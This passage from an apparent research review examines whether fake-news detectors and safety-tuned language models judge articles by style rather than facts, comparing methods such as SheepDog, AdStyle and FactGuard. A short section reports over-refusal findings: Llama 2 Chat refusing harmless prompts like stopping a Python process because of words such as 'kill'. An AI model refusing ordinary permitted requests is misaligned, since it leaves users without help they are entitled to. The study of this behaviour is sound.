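The new ranking doesn't establish that by itself. Suppose a base model accepts 80% of falsehoods from the assistant and 70% from the user, and the tuned version accepts 40% and 50%. The order has reversed, but the tuned model accepts fewer falsehoods from both. The base models also had no built-in way to mark who was speaking, so the researchers devised their own markers, which may have affected the ranking.

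The misleading paragraphs came in three versions: a logical argument, an appeal to credibility and an emotional appeal. Han and colleagues found that their result about roles largely held for all three. Comparing how often each version misled a model before and after tuning would partially test reliance on style. The test would be partial because it would include no paragraphs that argue for true answers, and because the three versions may differ in their arguments as well as their tone.

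Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal signals of base and tuned models. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they studied the base version, the official instruction-tuned version, and a third version tuned only on example answers.

One experiment used pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded where this made the model favour "true". On all seven datasets, the resulting maps for the base and official tuned versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was also very similar in the two versions, but the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless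 ones, which controls refusals, differed between them.

If the same is true of news articles, tuning may change how a model responds more than it changes how the model represents truth. A safety-tuned model could then contain the same information about a sensational article as its base version but give a different verdict. But Du and colleagues used short, plain statements, so their results are not direct evidence about the effect of tone.

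### Why safety tuning could have either effect

Safety tuning often rewards the answers that raters prefer. Suppose an alarming post makes a false claim about cannabis oil, and raters prefer a wary reply. The model could earn the reward by reacting to either the false claim or the alarming tone. If nearly all the false posts in the tuning data are alarming, reacting to tone earns about as much reward as checking the claim, and the model can learn the same shortcut as a fine-tuned detector.

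The opposite could happen if raters also reward the model for correcting falsehoods told in a sober tone and penalise it for doubting true stories told in lurid prose. Tone would then no longer predict the reward. The effect of safety tuning may therefore depend on whether the tuning data cover all four combinations of truth and style. Outsiders usually can't check this. For example, the developers of the models that Han and colleagues studied don't disclose the details of their tuning data.

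Tests of *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request, suggest that safety tuning can make models react to particular words. The best-known early test is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (meaning stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The chat version of Llama 2 refused many of the safe prompts, apparently because of words like "kill". Results from 2023 are a poor guide to how often current models refuse safe prompts.

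In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that models refused requests more reliably when the harm was stated than when they had to infer it. This is consistent with tuning that makes models respond partly to how a request is expressed.

A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a program might still judge articles about killings correctly, because refusing a request is different from calling a claim false. Researchers could test whether the word also affects truth judgements by using pairs like "Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century" and "Smallpox caused about 300 million deaths in the twentieth century". Both sentences make the same true claim, so a model that calls the first false more often is reacting to the wording.

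### Training on several styles

Whatever caused a detector's reliance on style, further training might reduce it. SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues built on RoBERTa, learns from each training article in three versions. GPT-3.5 rewrites the original once in a tone typical of reliable news ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and once in a tone typical of unreliable news ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). Training then minimises the sum of three penalties:

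Total loss = news loss + style loss + attribution loss

The news loss penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. The style loss penalises any difference between the prediction for the original and the predictions for its rewrites. The attribution loss trains SheepDog to predict the reasons for calling an article fake as well as the verdict. GPT-3.5 chose these reasons for the fake training articles from a list that included "lack of credible sources".

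Wu and colleagues removed the parts in turn to see which mattered. The table gives F1 scores for the test in which true articles imitate the *National Enquirer* and false ones imitate CNN.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no style training | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog without the reasons | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
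| SheepDog, complete | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewrites. Predicting reasons, the part meant to direct the detector towards content, added less than one point on each dataset. The extra training did not lower scores on the original articles, and on LUN SheepDog scored 93.0, compared with 82.1 for RoBERTa.

On LUN, SheepDog scored about 86 when its lurid training rewrites were all "sensational" but only about 77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". The two tones sound almost interchangeable, so SheepDog's robustness may depend on how closely the training styles resemble the test styles.

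### Searching for rewrites that confuse the detector

Researchers who choose a few tones in advance may miss the ones that cause the most trouble. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, therefore automated the search. Their method, AdStyle, repeats these steps for ten rounds:

1. A language model reads earlier rewriting instructions, along with scores for how much each one confused the detector, and proposes 30 new instructions.
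2. Another model applies each instruction to 30 training articles, and the detector judges the results.
3. The program selects three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning according to a language model, and differ from one another.
4. The detector trains on the original articles and on versions rewritten with those three instructions.

The confusion score is |0.5 − AUC|, so the most confusing instructions bring the detector's AUC close to 0.5. The search soon selected tones that a person would be unlikely to choose, such as "a cryptic and enigmatic tone".

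Park and colleagues then rewrote PolitiFact's test articles in the styles of four publishers. The average AUC was 0.855 for a detector without style training, 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.940 for AdStyle. With a tenth of the training data, the scores were 0.611, 0.653 and 0.783. On GossipCop, AdStyle beat SheepDog by only 0.005 with the full data.

Removing the feedback from earlier rounds lowered AdStyle's average on PolitiFact the most, to 0.883. Choosing three of the 30 proposed instructions at random lowered it only to 0.930.

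These scores don't show that AdStyle ignores style. Each test set seems to have imitated a single publisher, so true and false articles had the same style. A detector that labeled every article in tabloid prose false could also have a high AUC, if it rated the false articles slightly more likely to be false. Testing on true articles in tabloid prose and false articles in a reputable publisher's style would reveal this problem, as would separate error rates for true and false articles.

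### Removing the style before judging

In Wan and colleagues' Shortcut Mitigation Framework (SMF), a language model rewrites every article before it reaches the detector, in both training and use, so that the detector has fewer cues to learn. The language model can paraphrase the article, summarise it, or make its sentiment neutral.

SMF was tested on the datasets in which the link between an added cue and the label had been reversed. The table shows the DeBERTa detector's average accuracy, which was 80% on the original articles.

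| Cue added by rewriting | No treatment | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19% | 23% | 45% | 44% |
| Tone | 7% | 53% | 49% | 51% |
| Word choice | 6% | 57% | 34% | 42% |
| Author's age | 75% | 72% | 70% | 72% |

The gains are large, but none of the treatments restored the original accuracy. The bottom row helps explain why. Rewriting for age added no cue that people could recognise, so the drop of two to five points there is roughly the effect of SMF itself. If paraphrasing had completely removed the tone, accuracy should also have been about 72%. It was 53%, so the detector probably still picked up traces of the original tone.

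Applying two treatments can remove more of these traces. On a vaccine dataset with added sentiment, accuracy was 45% after neutral rewriting, 58% after summarising, and 67% or 69% after both, depending on the order.

A summary can also remove the falsehood. If a false report said that Apollo 11 brought back 42 kilograms of rock, and the summary said only that the crew brought back rock, the detector would receive a true statement labelled false. Neutral rewriting might weaken "cannabis oil WIPES OUT cancer" to "cannabis oil may help cancer patients".

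The AdSent detector of Tahmasebi and colleagues also neutralises the tone of every article before classifying it with a LLaMA-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on neutralised articles. To check that neutralising erased the starting tone, the researchers made PolitiFact articles positive or negative and then neutralised them. On these articles, LLaMA-3.1-8B, prompted without fine-tuning, had an F1 within two points of its score on articles neutralised directly.

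This method depends on retraining. Without retraining, the prompted model flagged only 36% of the false PolitiFact articles after neutralising, whereas AdSent flagged 84% of them and accepted 91% of the true ones. AdSent also had a higher F1 than SheepDog on the *National Enquirer* and CNN test (85.5 compared with 81.0).

Some of that lead may come from the underlying model, since LLaMA-3.1-8B is far larger than the RoBERTa model SheepDog uses. Tahmasebi and colleagues compared AdSent with smaller fine-tuned detectors and with prompted models, but not with LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the original articles. That comparison would show how much neutralising contributed.

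### Extracting the facts first

*FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract an article's topic and main events, leaving out as much of the style as possible. Its detector, FactGuard, also receives a language model's comments on whether the story fits common sense, and learns how much weight to give them.

However, FactGuard still reads the original article too, so it can still use the style. To measure what each input contributed, He and colleagues also trained detectors on parts of the input. These are the macro-F1 scores on ordinary, unrewritten test articles:

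| Input | GossipCop | Weibo21 |
|---|---|---|
| Original article only | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Extracted topic and events only | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Common-sense comments only | 69.8 | 67.8 |
| Extracted content and comments, no original | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| All three | 80.5 | 80.1 |

On GossipCop, the extracted content worked as well as the full article, so the original prose apparently adds little there. On Weibo21, the extracted content scored nearly eight points lower than the full article, which could be because the extraction left out useful stylistic cues or factual details.

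He and colleagues didn't test FactGuard on restyled articles, so its higher scores are not evidence that it resists changes in style. A version that reads only the extracted content would be more promising for resisting them, even though it scored lower on ordinary articles. The team also trained FactGuard-D, a version that needs less compute, to imitate the full system using only the original text, so its input includes the article's style.

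### Changing the prompt

Users of proprietary models often can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* warns that prompt-based detection is sensitive to instructions and generalises unreliably. For example, the expert-role prompt in Lai's study corrected 77 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 155 errors on true celebrity stories.

Chance can't easily explain all of those corrections. The plain rerun described earlier reversed 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's original rejections. The model had rejected the 155 stories both times, so its verdicts on them should be less likely than that to change again. Without a new prompt, at most about 59 should change, so the expert role probably caused at least 18 of the corrections.

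The same prompt corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 errors and made the model reject 7 true stories it had accepted before, so the total number of errors rose to 37. The sample is small, but this result gives no reason to expect that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

The DeepSeek result also probably reflects distrust of celebrity news more than reliance on tone. To test whether the prompt reduces reliance on style, researchers would have to run all four cells with and without the prompt and compare the style effects.

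### Retesting on styles the detector has not seen

A detector can become robust to the styles in its training data and still fail on others. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested SheepDog on GossipCop articles rewritten with neutral sentiment. Its macro-F1 fell from 77.1 on the originals to 39.6 on the neutral versions, where a DeBERTa detector with no style training scored 70.4.

SheepDog's threshold had clearly shifted, since it called nearly all the neutral articles false. It was also worse at telling true from false on these articles, with a d′ of 0.35, while its score on the originals implies a d′ of about 1.5 or more. Changing the threshold alone therefore could not have restored its accuracy.

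The result is surprising because SheepDog had trained on "neutral" rewrites, although the test rewrites used a different instruction and possibly a different model. SheepDog may have learned to ignore GPT-3.5's version of neutral prose but not neutral prose in general. It still scored 83.0 on neutralised PolitiFact articles, so the failure also depended on the dataset.

Park and colleagues did some of this retesting. When Gemini-Pro, rather than GPT-3.5, imitated the publishers, AdStyle's average AUC on PolitiFact was 0.912, compared with 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 without style training. AdStyle also scored between 0.921 and 0.946 on four other kinds of rewrite, including summaries and articles that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. These results are encouraging, but they all come from PolitiFact, where SheepDog also held up well. Neutralised GossipCop articles would be a harder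 test.

A stricter procedure would leave out one style at a time. With five styles, researchers would train the detector five times, each time training on four styles and testing on the fifth. A rewriter from another developer should produce the test versions. Each style should appear with both true and false articles. Researchers should report the two error rates separately, because SheepDog's 96% detection rate on the neutralised false articles from GossipCop would look excellent on its own.

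### Checking facts or using another shortcut

A detector can give the same verdict in every style without checking facts. For example, it might call an article false whenever a certain politician appears. The name stays in every rewrite, so the verdict wouldn't change and SheepDog's style loss would be zero. The news loss wouldn't prevent this either if the name predicts the label in the training data.

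SheepDog scored 93.0 on LUN after training on LUN, but only 66.3 after training on PolitiFact. This gap suggests that it learned at least some regularities specific to its training data. The evidence is not conclusive, because a detector could check facts well and still disagree with many of LUN's publisher-based labels.

Consistent verdicts can be mistaken for fact-checking, as with the cannabis article from the start. SheepDog correctly classified all three versions as false, and its top reason each time was "false and misleading information". It could have given that reason without any information about cancer trials, because it learned to give reasons from GPT-3.5's explanations of articles already labelled fake and may have learned to attach this one to miracle cures.

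The edited pairs described earlier can distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could give SheepDog the sentence "Cannabis oil eliminates cancer in patients who take it" and a version with "does not eliminate", both in the same sober style. A detector that checks the claims should label the first version false and the second true. If SheepDog labels both false, it has probably replaced a shortcut based on style with one based on topic. The test would need many such pairs, on topics that appear with both labels in the training data.
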